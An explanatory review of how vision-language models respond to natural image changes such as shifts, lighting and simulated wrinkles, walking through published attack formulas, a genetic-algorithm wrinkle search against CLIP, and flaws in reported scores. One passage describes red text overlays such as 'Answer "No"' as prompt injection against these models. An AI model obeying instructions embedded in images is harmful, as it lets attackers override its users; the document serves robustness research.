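# Robustness of vision-language models to wrinkles, lighting and other natural image changes

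## Pixel budgets and natural changes: what is being tested

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes images and text and either relates them or produces text about them. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. A model is robust to a change in its input if its output stays correct when the change should not matter. Most research on robustness deals with tiny changes to pixel values, which an attacker computes to cause an error and keeps under a fixed cap, called a pixel budget. A natural transformation is a change that ordinary physical or imaging conditions could cause, such as creased paper, a shift in lighting, a tilted camera or a resized file. It must be plausible but has no pixel budget, so it can alter pixel values far more than a capped attack while people still recognise the scene.

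Even slight natural changes can change a model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. The model answered yes, but when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no. The probability it gave its answer also changed widely, so a near-tie between yes and no does not explain the change.

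### From pixels to words

Vision-language models that write text usually have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, classifies images very well when given them as a sequence of patches. The 14 in ViT-L/14, a common encoder, is the side of a patch in pixels. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many robustness studies use, resizes each image to 336 by 336 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. For each patch, the encoder computes a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows in the context of the image.

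The encoder is often a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that an image and a matching text end up close together in one vector space. The connector converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of a question, and the language model then writes the answer. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which developers freeze a ready-made encoder and train only the connector. LLaVA-1.5 joins CLIP to the language model Vicuna in this way, and OpenFlamingo joins the same CLIP encoder to another language model, MPT.

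Models that share an encoder share its weaknesses, so an image made to fool one of them may also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Patches matter too, because a two-pixel shift moves detail across their borders all over the image and slightly changes the content of nearly every patch. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that links dividing an image into patches with aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a coarse grid samples fine detail. They also warn that it is hard to tell which of the model's parts failed, because they all produce the answer together.

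### Three tasks and how to score them

In zero-shot classification, the model picks a label for an image from a list of class names, with no extra training on those classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the method: treat the class names as candidate captions and choose the one that CLIP finds most likely to belong to the image. In the notation of Schlarmann and colleagues, the image encoder φ maps an image x to a vector, the text encoder ψ does the same for a prompt t_k such as "A photo of" followed by the name of class k, and the score of class k is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

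$$f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)).$$

The class with the highest score wins. This task needs no language model that writes text, so it tests the encoders almost directly.

Models can also be tested on captioning, where they describe an image in a sentence or two, and on visual question answering, where they answer a question about it. Both tasks involve the whole pipeline and are harder to score. *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated wrinkles, used the language model GPT-4 to judge whether each caption fitted the image and whether each answer agreed with the correct one. Multiple-choice questions reduce the need for a judge. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) let the model write a response and then extracted the option it had chosen, while Wani and colleagues computed the probability of every option and took the highest.

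A tester can count wrong answers or changed answers, and the two counts can differ a great deal. When Wani and colleagues shifted images shown to the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right. More than 1,300 answers changed, but the number of right answers fell by only 76, so accuracy alone would make the model look almost unaffected.

### Norms, budgets and a set of stripes

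Computers commonly store a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them all between 0 and 1. If x is the original list of numbers and z the changed one, two norms are in common use for the size of the change:

$$\|z-x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i-x_i|, \qquad \|z-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i-x_i)^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root, so many small changes can count for as much as a few large ones. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, under the chosen norm, does not exceed a fixed budget ε. For an image x with correct label y, Schlarmann and colleagues define an adversarial image z as a valid image that meets two conditions:

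$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The altered image z stays within the budget, and the classifier gets it wrong. The tests use budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The larger is the usual choice for ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. It lets each pixel value change by at most four steps out of 255, about 1.6% of the range, which people do not normally notice.

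If an image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, provided the column that leaves at one edge comes back in at the other. A person still sees the same stripes, but each pixel value has changed by 255/255, nearly 64 times the budget of 4/255. In a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, the L2 norm of the change is about 582, whereas changing every value by the full 4/255 would give about 9. No image of that size is farther from the original in either norm.

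A larger budget does not help. One wide enough to admit the shifted stripes is 255/255, and that budget admits every possible image.

The norm also depends on the picture as much as on the movement. If a smooth grey ramp brightens by one step per column, shifting it by one pixel changes it by only 1/255 away from the edges, well inside the budget. For a small displacement, the change at each pixel is roughly the distance moved times the local slope in brightness, so fur, foliage and print give large norms and a clear sky gives almost none. The effect of lighting depends on the picture too. Dimming a photograph by a tenth darkens a white pixel by 25.5/255, more than six times the budget, but doesn't change a black pixel.

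### Early spatial attacks on image classifiers

The argument predates today's vision-language models and arose with image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) observed that researchers had settled on norms because images close together in a norm look alike. But two images can also look alike and be far apart in the norm. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with noticing in 2015 that small rotations and translations (sideways or vertical shifts) fool neural networks.

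Engstrom and colleagues described each change with three numbers, an angle θ and a shift (δu, δv). With the centre of the image as the origin, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image, and tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. They counted an image as a failure if any combination caused an error. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (very small photographs) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Rotating a picture also pushes its corners out of the frame, so the classifier loses information. To check whether this explained the errors, they placed the images on a larger black canvas where nothing could be cut off. ImageNet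 accuracy under the same search was even lower, at 15%.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, allowed far more freedom. They gave every pixel of the output its own displacement (Δu, Δv), which says from how far away in the original image to take its value. Such a map is a displacement field. Where it points between pixels, a weighted average of the four nearest ones supplies the value. Their method looks for the field f that minimises

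$$L_{adv}(x,f) + \tau L_{flow}(f).$$

The first term measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen wrong class still falls short of the best other class. The term L_flow replaces the norm. It adds up, over all neighbouring pixels p and q, how differently the two move:

$$L_{flow}(f) = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

The constant τ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and keeping the warp smooth. If the whole image moves by one pixel, neighbouring pixels move together, so L_flow is zero. This holds even for the shifted stripes, which are as far as possible from the original in a pixel norm. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for about 99% of images on both networks tested.

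### Four choices behind every robustness figure

These experiments differ in which image changes the tester allowed, whether anyone searched those changes for ones that make the model fail, what the attacker could see of the model, and what counted as still the same image. Readers need to know all four to interpret any robustness figure.

| Test | Family of changes | Search | What the attacker sees | Limit on the change |
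|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | any change to pixel values | follows gradients | gradients | L-infinity budget of 2/255 or 4/255 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, grid | rotation and shift | all 775 combinations | the model's outputs | 30 degrees, about a tenth of the image |
| Xiao and colleagues | a displacement for every pixel | follows gradients | gradients | penalty on uneven movement |
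| Hu and colleagues | simulated wrinkles | genetic algorithm | scores of a CLIP model | preset ranges, similarity measures |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | shifts, padding, cropping, scaling, rotation, added text | none, 27 preset versions | no attacker | small preset values |
| Saxena and colleagues | 49 kinds of distortion | none, 133 preset settings | no attacker | up to three preset strengths |

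The number of parameters in a family of image changes determines how thoroughly a tester can examine it. With three parameters, a tester can check every point on a grid. Displacing every pixel of a 299 by 299 image takes almost 179,000 numbers, too many for any grid to cover. The wrinkle attack lies in between, with a modest set of parameters such as strength and frequency. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a classifier are scattered among safe ones, so even a model that passes at every grid point may fail between two of them.

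A searched transformation has parameters chosen by repeated trials to make a model fail, while an unsearched one has parameters set in advance or drawn at random. Searching can greatly lower measured accuracy, even when the model and the permitted changes stay the same. Engstrom and colleagues' standard ImageNet classifier scored 76% on unchanged images, 63% under one random rotation and shift, 48% when they kept the worst of ten random tries, and 31% when they kept the worst result from the full grid. The 63% is the better guide to ordinary use, and the 31% is the accuracy under the worst changes the search found.

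Many published figures fall between the two. The tester runs a fixed list of changes, with no search, and checks whether any of them altered the answer. On NaturalBench, a set of questions about everyday photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 7% of their trials on Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed the answer, while 36% of images had at least one change among their 27 versions. Both numbers are correct, and either could be reported as the headline figure. If every trial had failed independently at 7%, about 86% of images would have changed at least once. The actual share is much lower, so the failures must cluster in certain images.

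"Worst case" has two meanings in these studies. Saxena and colleagues use it for the single setting, out of 133, that lowers average accuracy the most. Engstrom and colleagues choose the worst change separately for each image, which gives equal or lower accuracy over the same set of changes.

An attacker's access to the model ranges from complete to none. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the error. An attacker who can only submit images may still see the score for each class. Without those scores, the attacker can build the image against another model and hope that it transfers to the target. Hu and colleagues combined the last two approaches. Their search tried up to 350 wrinkled versions of each image against the scores of a CLIP model, and they then tested the finished images on models that write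 captions and answers, without any further search. Among these models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo contain one of the CLIP encoders used in the search, so they were less different from the search's target than they might seem.

Access to a model's gradients lets an attacker reliably find bad cases among norm-bounded perturbations, but it helps much less with rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 gradient steps per image, and ImageNet accuracy was still 63%, barely lower than with a single random rotation and shift. The error has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, so an attacker who follows the gradient gets stuck on a low one. A study that claims robustness to rotation because gradient attacks failed has weak evidence unless someone has also tried random or grid search.

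The least settled choice is what counts as the same image. It can mean that people cannot tell the two versions apart, or only that they recognise the same scene. Xiao and colleagues came close to testing the stricter sense by showing 93 online workers an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asking which looked more realistic. The workers picked the warped one 47% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A photograph tilted by 30 degrees would meet only the looser sense, because people would notice the tilt but still recognise the object. Hu and colleagues used automatic similarity measures during their search, then had the model GPT-4o rate how natural the images looked. That rating does not show whether the object is still recognisable, because a realistic wrinkle can hide the thing the question is about.

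Whether a changed answer is an error also depends on the question. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that rotating an image may properly change the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" but should not change the answer to whether there is an elephant in the room. They also wrote phrases such as 'Answer "No"' in red across some of their images. This leaves the scene visible but adds an instruction, and Wani and colleagues class such overlays as prompt injection, an attack that inserts commands into a model's input. The overlays need to be separated from the other changes when interpreting Rosenfeld and colleagues' results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all the changes, 93% of images had at least one altered answer. The overlays alone affected 92%, and no geometric change affected more than 19%.

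## How to generate wrinkled test images

Hu and colleagues generate wrinkles with formulas, so a tester can add them to any photograph. The method lays an imaginary uneven surface over the picture, shifts the picture's content according to the surface's slope, and then changes each point's brightness according to the surface's height there. A search repeats these steps with new settings to find a version that a CLIP model mislabels.

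### Building the surface

Each position in the image has coordinates (u, v), which Hu and colleagues call normalised. This usually means that they run from 0 at one edge to 1 at the opposite edge, whatever the image's size in pixels. The height of the surface is the sum of a large-scale, a medium-scale and a small-scale part:

$$z(u,v) = z_L(u,v) + z_M(u,v) + z_S(u,v).$$

The large-scale part supplies the overall bend, and the other two add finer detail. Each part consists of ripples around randomly placed centres. At scale s, the height is

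$$z_s(u,v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K_s} a_s\,\phi_s(d_{s,k})\,e^{-\lambda_s d_{s,k}},$$

where K_s is the number of centres, a_s is the strength of the ripples, λ_s is the decay (how quickly a ripple dies away) and d_{s,k} is the straight-line distance from (u, v) to centre k. The function φ gives the ripple its wave shape. At the large and small scales it is a sine with frequency ω, and at the medium scale it averages a sine and a cosine:

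$$\phi_L(d)=\sin(\omega_L\pi d), \qquad \phi_S(d)=\sin(\omega_S\pi d), \qquad \phi_M(d)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sin(\omega_{M1}\pi d)+\cos(\omega_{M2}\pi d)\right].$$

Hu and colleagues limited the search to these ranges:

| Setting | Large scale | Medium scale | Small scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength a | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Number of centres K | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 |
| Frequency ω | no range given | no range given | no range given |
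| Decay λ | no range given | no range given | no range given |

There are 13 settings here, because the medium scale has two frequencies. Two more settings control the displacement and two control the brightness, so there are 17 numbers to search. Each image also has 12 to 18 ripple centres, and the method draws both coordinates of each centre at random. The surface therefore depends on 24 to 36 random numbers, more than the 17 that the search controls.

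The height depends only on the distance from each centre, so the ripples around each one are circular. A dozen overlapping rings produce an irregular surface, but nothing in the formula produces long, straight folds like those in a creased letter. Hu and colleagues present the model as a compact approximation and do not simulate how paper or cloth bends in three dimensions. Their results therefore apply more directly to rippled surfaces than to sharply folded ones.

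### From slope to displacement

The method moves the image's content in proportion to the slope of the surface:

$$r_u = \gamma_u\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial u}, \qquad r_v = \gamma_v\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}.$$

The point at (u, v) in the new image takes its value from (u + r_u, v + r_v) in the original. The constants γ_u and γ_v, both between 0.4 and 0.6, set how far the content moves horizontally and vertically. The picture bends only where the slope of the surface changes, because a constant slope moves every point by the same amount and so shifts the whole picture without distorting it.

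A single large-scale source shows the size of the effect. Put its centre in the middle of the picture and take a point a quarter of the picture's width to the right, so that d = 0.25. Strength 0.5 and γ_u = 0.5 are within the reported ranges. The frequency ω = 2 and the decay λ = 3 are illustrative. The height at this point is

$$z = 0.5 \times \sin(2\pi \times 0.25) \times e^{-3 \times 0.25} = 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.472 = 0.236,$$

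and the slope, moving away from the centre, is

$$a\,e^{-\lambda d}\left[\omega\pi\cos(\omega\pi d) - \lambda\sin(\omega\pi d)\right] = 0.236 \times \left[0 - 3\right] = -0.709.$$

The wave is at its crest here, so the slope comes entirely from the decay. Multiplying by γ_u gives r_u = −0.354. The vertical displacement is zero because the point is level with the centre.

The formula leaves the unit of 0.354 unclear. If it is a fraction of the image width, the content moves by more than a third of the picture. In an image 336 pixels wide, column 252 would then show what used to be in column 133, on the other side of the ripple's centre. If it is a number of pixels, the content hardly moves. The unit could also be half the image width, because NVIDIA's *GridSample*, a function that resamples images in this way, uses coordinates from −1 to 1. A programmer might also compute the slope as the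 difference in height between neighbouring pixels, which gives a far smaller number than the slope per image width.

| Unit of distance for the slope | Unit of the displacement | Shift in a 336-pixel-wide image |
|---|---|---|
| image width | image width | 119 pixels |
| half the width | half the width | 60 pixels |
| image width | pixel | 0.35 pixels |
| pixel | image width | 0.35 pixels |
| pixel | pixel | 0.001 pixels |

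The largest and smallest shifts differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and Hu and colleagues link to no code that would show which is right. They do describe the altered images as visually subtle, which narrows the possibilities. Close to the centre of a large-scale source, the displacement approaches γaωπ, which is about 0.5ω when γ and a are both 0.4, their lowest reported values. If the unit is the image width, keeping the shift below 5% of the width requires a frequency under 0.1. One full ripple would then span at least 20 image widths, too wide for anyone to see as a wrinkle. Using half the width as the unit leads to much the same problem.

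The third row of the table is more plausible if the frequencies are high. A small-scale source with strength 0.4, γ = 0.5 and ω = 10 makes ripples about 67 pixels apart and moves the content by up to 6 pixels, which would look like a gentle wave. This is only an inference from the formulas, and the authors' code may contain an undocumented scaling step.

Someone rebuilding the method can at least rule out impossible wrinkles by checking the pixels from left to right across the new image. The position in the original image from which each pixel takes its value should also move from left to right. Where that position moves back to the left, the new image repeats a strip of content in mirror image, which an ordinary crease does not do.

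A displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the method uses bilinear interpolation, the same weighted average as Xiao and colleagues. With no vertical movement, the average involves only two pixels. If a pixel has the value 200 and its left neighbour 100, sampling 0.354 pixels to the left gives 0.646 × 200 + 0.354 × 100, or about 165. So even a shift too small for most people to notice can change a value at a sharp edge by 35/255, almost nine times a budget of 4/255.

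Some positions fall outside the picture, so the software has to fill in a value for them. NVIDIA lets the user choose between zeros, the nearest border value and a reflection of the image. The equivalent function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, uses zeros by default, which appear black in an ordinary image. Hu and colleagues do not report their choice, which would matter with large displacements because black patches along the edges could cause errors unrelated to wrinkles.

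### Shading the surface

After bending the image, Hu and colleagues change its brightness. They rescale the surface so that its lowest point has height 0 and its highest point height 1, call the rescaled height ẑ, and multiply each pixel of the bent image x_w by

$$L(u,v) = b + \beta\,\hat z(u,v).$$

They then clip any value outside the valid range. The base brightness b lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and the amplitude β between 0.2 and 0.4.

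With b = 0.6 and β = 0.3, in the middle of both ranges, a pixel of value 200 at the lowest point becomes 200 × 0.6 = 120. This change of 80/255 is 20 times a budget of 4/255. At the highest point the factor is 0.9, so the pixel becomes 180, a change of five times the budget. These settings darken the whole picture, some parts more than others.

The brightness change can be large, although Hu and colleagues describe it as mild and the attack as mainly a deformation. Because b never exceeds 0.8, the lowest point always loses at least a fifth of its brightness. No point becomes brighter unless b + β exceeds 1, which happens only a quarter of the time if both are drawn uniformly from their ranges. At the darkest setting, with b = 0.4 and β = 0.2, every part of the picture loses at least 40% of its brightness.

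The rescaling also makes the shading independent of the size of the wrinkles. Halving every strength halves the displacement but leaves ẑ and the shading unchanged, so an almost flat surface darkens the picture as much as a heavily wrinkled one. If the displacement really is a fraction of a pixel, most of the visible change could be uneven darkening.

The shading also doesn't follow the light as it would on a real surface. Hu and colleagues justify it by citing research showing that the brightness of a matt surface depends on which way the surface faces, but their formula uses height instead. A ridge lit from one side should be brighter on that side than on the other, but the formula gives both sides the same brightness at the same height.

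The test therefore mixes bending with darkening, and none of the reported ablations (experiments that remove or vary one part of a method) separates the two. A tester can separate them with two extra runs, one with γ_u and γ_v set to zero, which leaves only the darkening, and one with L set to 1 everywhere, which leaves only the bending. Without those runs, an error that seems to come from the bending may come from the darkening instead.

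### How the search works

Hu and colleagues search for damaging wrinkles with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. Each candidate is a set of wrinkle settings. For each one, the algorithm samples ripple centres, makes the wrinkled image, runs the CLIP model on it and computes a fitness score. It keeps the best candidates, combines the settings of good ones to make new candidates, changes some settings at random and adds a few entirely new candidates. If the scores stop improving for a set number of rounds, it replaces some of the candidates.

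The population has 8 candidates, so the limit of 350 images per photograph allows about 43 full rounds. Hu and colleagues ran the search separately for each of four CLIP models on 300 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 32 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model.

The fitness function combines damage to the model with similarity to the original photograph. The damage score starts from the probability p that the model gives the correct label:

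$$S_{adv} = -\log(p + \epsilon_{adv}).$$

The constant ε_adv is tiny and prevents the logarithm of zero. The score rises as the model loses confidence in the correct label. Hu and colleagues rescale it to lie between 0 and 1 and call the result S_ladv, but they do not explain how they rescale it. The similarity score is

$$S_{perc} = (1-\alpha_1)\,S_{SSIM} + \alpha_1\,(1 - S_{LPIPS}).$$

SSIM compares the structure of two images in small windows and is higher when the images are more similar. LPIPS compares their features inside a pre-trained neural network and is higher when the images differ more. The weight α_1 is 0.7.

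What the algorithm does with these scores depends on whether the model still gives the correct label:

$$F = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha_2)\,S_{ladv} + \alpha_2\,S_{perc} & \text{if the model is still right,}\\ 1 + \eta\,S_{perc} & \text{if the model is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The weight α_2 is 0.3. Suppose the model still answers correctly on one candidate but with less confidence, with S_ladv = 0.6, SSIM = 0.7 and LPIPS = 0.2. The candidate's similarity score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77, and its fitness is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.77 = 0.65. A second candidate fools the model but looks worse, with SSIM = 0.5 and LPIPS = 0.4, so its similarity score is 0.57. Hu and colleagues give no value for η, but if it is 0.5, the second candidate's fitness is 1 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 1.29, well above the first's. Only candidates that fool the model can score above 1, and they always do, so once the search has found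 one, only a better-looking candidate that also fools the model can replace it at the top.

Dimming an image generally lowers its SSIM less than bending it does. SSIM multiplies a comparison of average brightness by comparisons of contrast and pattern. Dimming a whole image by a quarter leaves the pattern intact and, by the standard formula, still gives an SSIM of about 0.92. Moving fine detail by a few pixels makes the patterns match less well. This part of the fitness function therefore favours candidates that rely on shading, which is another reason to test bending and shading separately.

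A photograph counts as a success if the model mislabels the wrinkled version, even if it also mislabelled the original. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), whose data and scoring Hu and colleagues followed, reports that OpenAI's CLIP mislabelled 7% of the unaltered photographs. If CLIP is still wrong about one of these after wrinkling, the second branch applies from the first round, and the search only looks for the least noticeable wrinkle. These errors lower the accuracy on wrinkled images even though the wrinkles didn't cause them, so a tester should compare that accuracy with the accuracy on the originals.

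### How much the search adds to luck

Random ripple centres make the search results hard to interpret. The same settings can fool the model with one arrangement of centres and fail with another, and the search keeps whichever image scored best. Over hundreds of tries, it can therefore succeed by chance. If one random wrinkle in a hundred fooled the model on a particular photograph, 350 independent draws would include at least one success 97% of the time.

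Hu and colleagues also report a random version of their attack. They don't define it, but Liu and colleagues use the same label for images generated without any optimisation. GPT-4o rated the random wrinkles as more natural than the searched ones on all four CLIP models. Hu and colleagues don't compare the search with the best of 350 random wrinkles per photograph, so nobody can tell how much of the damage comes from the genetic algorithm and how much from trying 350 times.

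Hu and colleagues tested different search budgets. The attack success rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, rose with the number of evaluations and levelled off near 350 evaluations. Random sampling would also produce a rising curve that flattens, so this result does not show whether the search works better than random sampling. They also varied the population size and chose 8 as the best compromise between success and computing time.

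### Which wrinkles do the damage

To compare large, medium and small ripples, Hu and colleagues ran the attack with each scale alone, with large and medium together, and with all three. Using all three gave the highest or nearly the highest success rate on every CLIP model. Among the single scales, small ripples were generally the most effective. Adding them to large and medium ripples also made the attack more effective.

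Fine detail would have more effect because the displacement depends on slope, and for ripples of equal height the slope grows with frequency. The small-scale ripples are weaker, with strengths of at most 0.5 against 0.8 for the others, but their higher frequency could more than make up for that. Nobody can check whether it does because the frequencies are missing.

The comparison has other weaknesses, because the number of ripples and the shading both change along with the ripples' fineness. The small scale has 6 to 8 ripple centres and the large scale only 2 to 4, and each version of the surface has its own pattern of light and dark, rescaled to the full amplitude. Small ripples might cause errors by bending fine details, by covering the picture with fine shadows, or both.

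Hu and colleagues also varied the two weights in the fitness function on one CLIP model, EVA-CLIP. Changing α_1, which sets the balance between SSIM and LPIPS, had little effect on attack success but affected GPT-4o's naturalness score more clearly. That score was highest when α_1 was 0.7. Liu and colleagues designed the rating and used a four-point scale, on which unaltered photographs scored 3.65.

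Hu and colleagues report that increasing α_2 generally raised attack success and clearly lowered naturalness, the opposite of what their formula implies. A larger α_2 gives more weight to similarity and less to fooling the model, so it should lower attack success and make the images look more natural. Hu and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off and do not mention that it contradicts the formula.

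This is partly because SSIM and LPIPS measure resemblance to the original photograph, while GPT-4o rates how natural an image looks, and an image can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. The rise in attack success is harder to explain. With α_2 at 1, the formula would make the search ignore the model's confidence until it happened to find a success. The weights may be swapped in either the code or the written formula, so that the code applies α_2 to the damage score and 1 − α_2 to the similarity score. The chosen value of 0.3 would then put 70% of the weight on similarity, rather than on damage as in the written formula. Anyone repeating the study should test both versions.

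### Rebuilding the test

The published settings are not enough to reproduce the images. Hu and colleagues leave out the frequencies, the decay values, the displacement unit and the treatment of the borders, as well as the mutation rate, the number of best candidates kept in each round and the number of rounds without progress that triggers a partial restart. Even with all the settings, a tester would need the coordinates of the ripple centres or the random seed that produced them.

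A month later, several of the same researchers described a similar search more fully in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They reported a population of 50, a limit of 200 rounds, a crossover rate of 0.8 (how often two candidates exchange settings) and a mutation rate of 0.1. Their attack used coloured light and had nine parameters, so copying these values would not recreate the wrinkle search. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 10,000 evaluations per photograph and Liu and colleagues about 4,000, compared with 350 for the wrinkles. A larger search budget therefore cannot explain why Hu and colleagues found wrinkles more damaging than Liu and colleagues' lighting changes.

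Public code exists for a different way of bending images, described by Lin et al. in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*. They bend copies of an image while building an attack, which helps the attack transfer between different types of neural network. They limit the strength and direction of the bending because random deformation can severely distort what an image shows.

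A tester who wants to use the wrinkle model has to choose the missing values and publish them. It is best to give the displacement in pixels for a given image size, along with the largest shift that occurs in each image, because pixels don't depend on the software's coordinate system. Each photograph needs at least four altered versions made within the same limits: the best wrinkle from the search, the best of an equal number of random wrinkles, the searched wrinkle without its shading, and the shading without the bend. Before any model is tested on these images, people should check that the correct label or answer is still visible.

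## What wrinkles do to captions and answers

Hu and colleagues gave the wrinkled images from their search to six models that write captions and answer questions, and used GPT-4 to score the output. All six scored lower than on the original photographs, by 17 to 40 points on captions and 23 to 31 points on questions.

### The photographs and the models

Hu and colleagues followed the setting of Liu and colleagues and took ten COCO photographs from each of 30 categories. Liu and colleagues' categories include airplane, banana, toilet and zebra. They picked photographs that show the object clearly and gave CLIP all 80 of COCO's object names to choose from. Only one name counts as correct for each photograph, so when a street scene contains both a bus and a traffic light, CLIP can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture.

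The six models are LLaVA-1.5, its successor LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo, two versions of BLIP-2, and InstructBLIP, which is a BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions. They have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each was tested on the images from the search against the CLIP model that Hu and colleagues list as its image encoder. That was OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 for four of the models and EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 for the other two.

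This pairing favours the attacker. A harder test would give LLaVA-1.5 the wrinkled images found by searching against EVA-CLIP. Hu and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't show how well the wrinkles would work against a model whose encoder the attacker doesn't know.

### The scores

The table gives scores for the original photographs, the lighting changes found by Liu and colleagues' search, and the best wrinkles from the wrinkle search. The drops are recomputed from these scores.

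| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, lighting | Captions, wrinkles | Drop from wrinkles | Questions, clean | Questions, lighting | Questions, wrinkles | Drop from wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 | 63.73 | 54.51 | 24.09 | 68 | 48 | 45 | 23 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 | 61.60 | 53.15 | 18.95 | 64 | 43 | 40 | 24 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 | 53.93 | 30.18 | 40.02 | 45 | 19 | 14 | 31 |
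| BLIP-2 with ViT-L | 75.10 | 60.93 | 58.21 | 16.89 | 63 | 38 | 32 | 31 |
| BLIP-2 with ViT-G | 74.96 | 62.01 | 57.08 | 17.88 | 54 | 33 | 28 | 26 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.50 | 63.20 | 56.57 | 19.93 | 68 | 44 | 41 | 27 |

A question score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 marked correct. A caption score is GPT-4's average rating converted to a percentage, so a score of 54.51 does not mean that about half the captions were right.

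Hu and colleagues report a drop of 50.02 for OpenFlamingo's captions, but 70.20 − 30.18 is 40.02. The mistake is probably in the drop, because they also give the score as 30.18 in the text. Even with the correction, OpenFlamingo has by far the largest drop on captions.

In the paper's examples, the caption for a wrinkled picture of a fighter jet on a runway includes a parked car, and the caption for a wrinkled picture of a bedroom includes two apples. A model that had correctly answered that the jet's engines were off answers that they are on after the wrinkling. Another counts two animals instead of three. The apples are invented, but the third animal may have been missed because the wrinkle hid it or made it hard to tell from its neighbour.

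### Where the clean scores came from

Hu and colleagues' clean scores and scores for earlier attacks match Liu and colleagues' to the second decimal, including the arithmetic errors. For example, Liu and colleagues report that their lighting attack lowers the caption score of BLIP-2 with ViT-G from 74.96 to 62.01, but they give the drop as 11.88 instead of 12.95. Hu and colleagues give the same wrong drop. A fresh run with GPT-4 as judge would be very unlikely to reproduce every score and the same subtraction error, so Hu and colleagues almost certainly copied these figures.

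In that case, every drop in the table compares Liu and colleagues' scores for captions of clean images with Hu and colleagues' scores for captions of wrinkled ones. If the second scoring was stricter, perhaps because it used a different version of GPT-4, the reported drops are too large.

The caption scores suggest that the marking changed. If a judge gives each of 300 captions a whole mark from 0 to 10, the average as a percentage is the total divided by 30, which always ends in 0, 3 or 7 when rounded to two decimals. Of the 30 caption scores that Liu and colleagues report, 26 end in one of these digits, whereas about nine would by chance. Of the six scores for the best wrinkles, only InstructBLIP's 56.57 does. Hu and colleagues may have had a different number of captions marked, or had each caption marked several times and averaged the results. Either would be reasonable, but they write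 that they evaluated all methods under the same protocol.

This is unlikely to explain a drop of 24 points, let alone 40, but it makes small differences in caption scores hard to trust. A tester can easily fix the problem by sending the captions for the clean and wrinkled images to the same version of the judge in one shuffled batch.

### How much damage random wrinkles do

Most of the loss appears before the search has contributed anything.

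| Model and task | Clean | Random wrinkles | Best wrinkles | Loss from random wrinkles | Extra loss from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, labels | 97 | 52 | 43 | 45 | 9 |
| Meta-CLIP, labels | 98 | 68 | 58 | 30 | 10 |
| EVA-CLIP, labels | 98 | 75 | 66 | 23 | 9 |
| OpenAI CLIP, labels | 93 | 53 | 42 | 40 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.6, captions | 72.10 | 54.45 | 53.15 | 17.65 | 1.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 68 | 55 | 45 | 13 | 10 |
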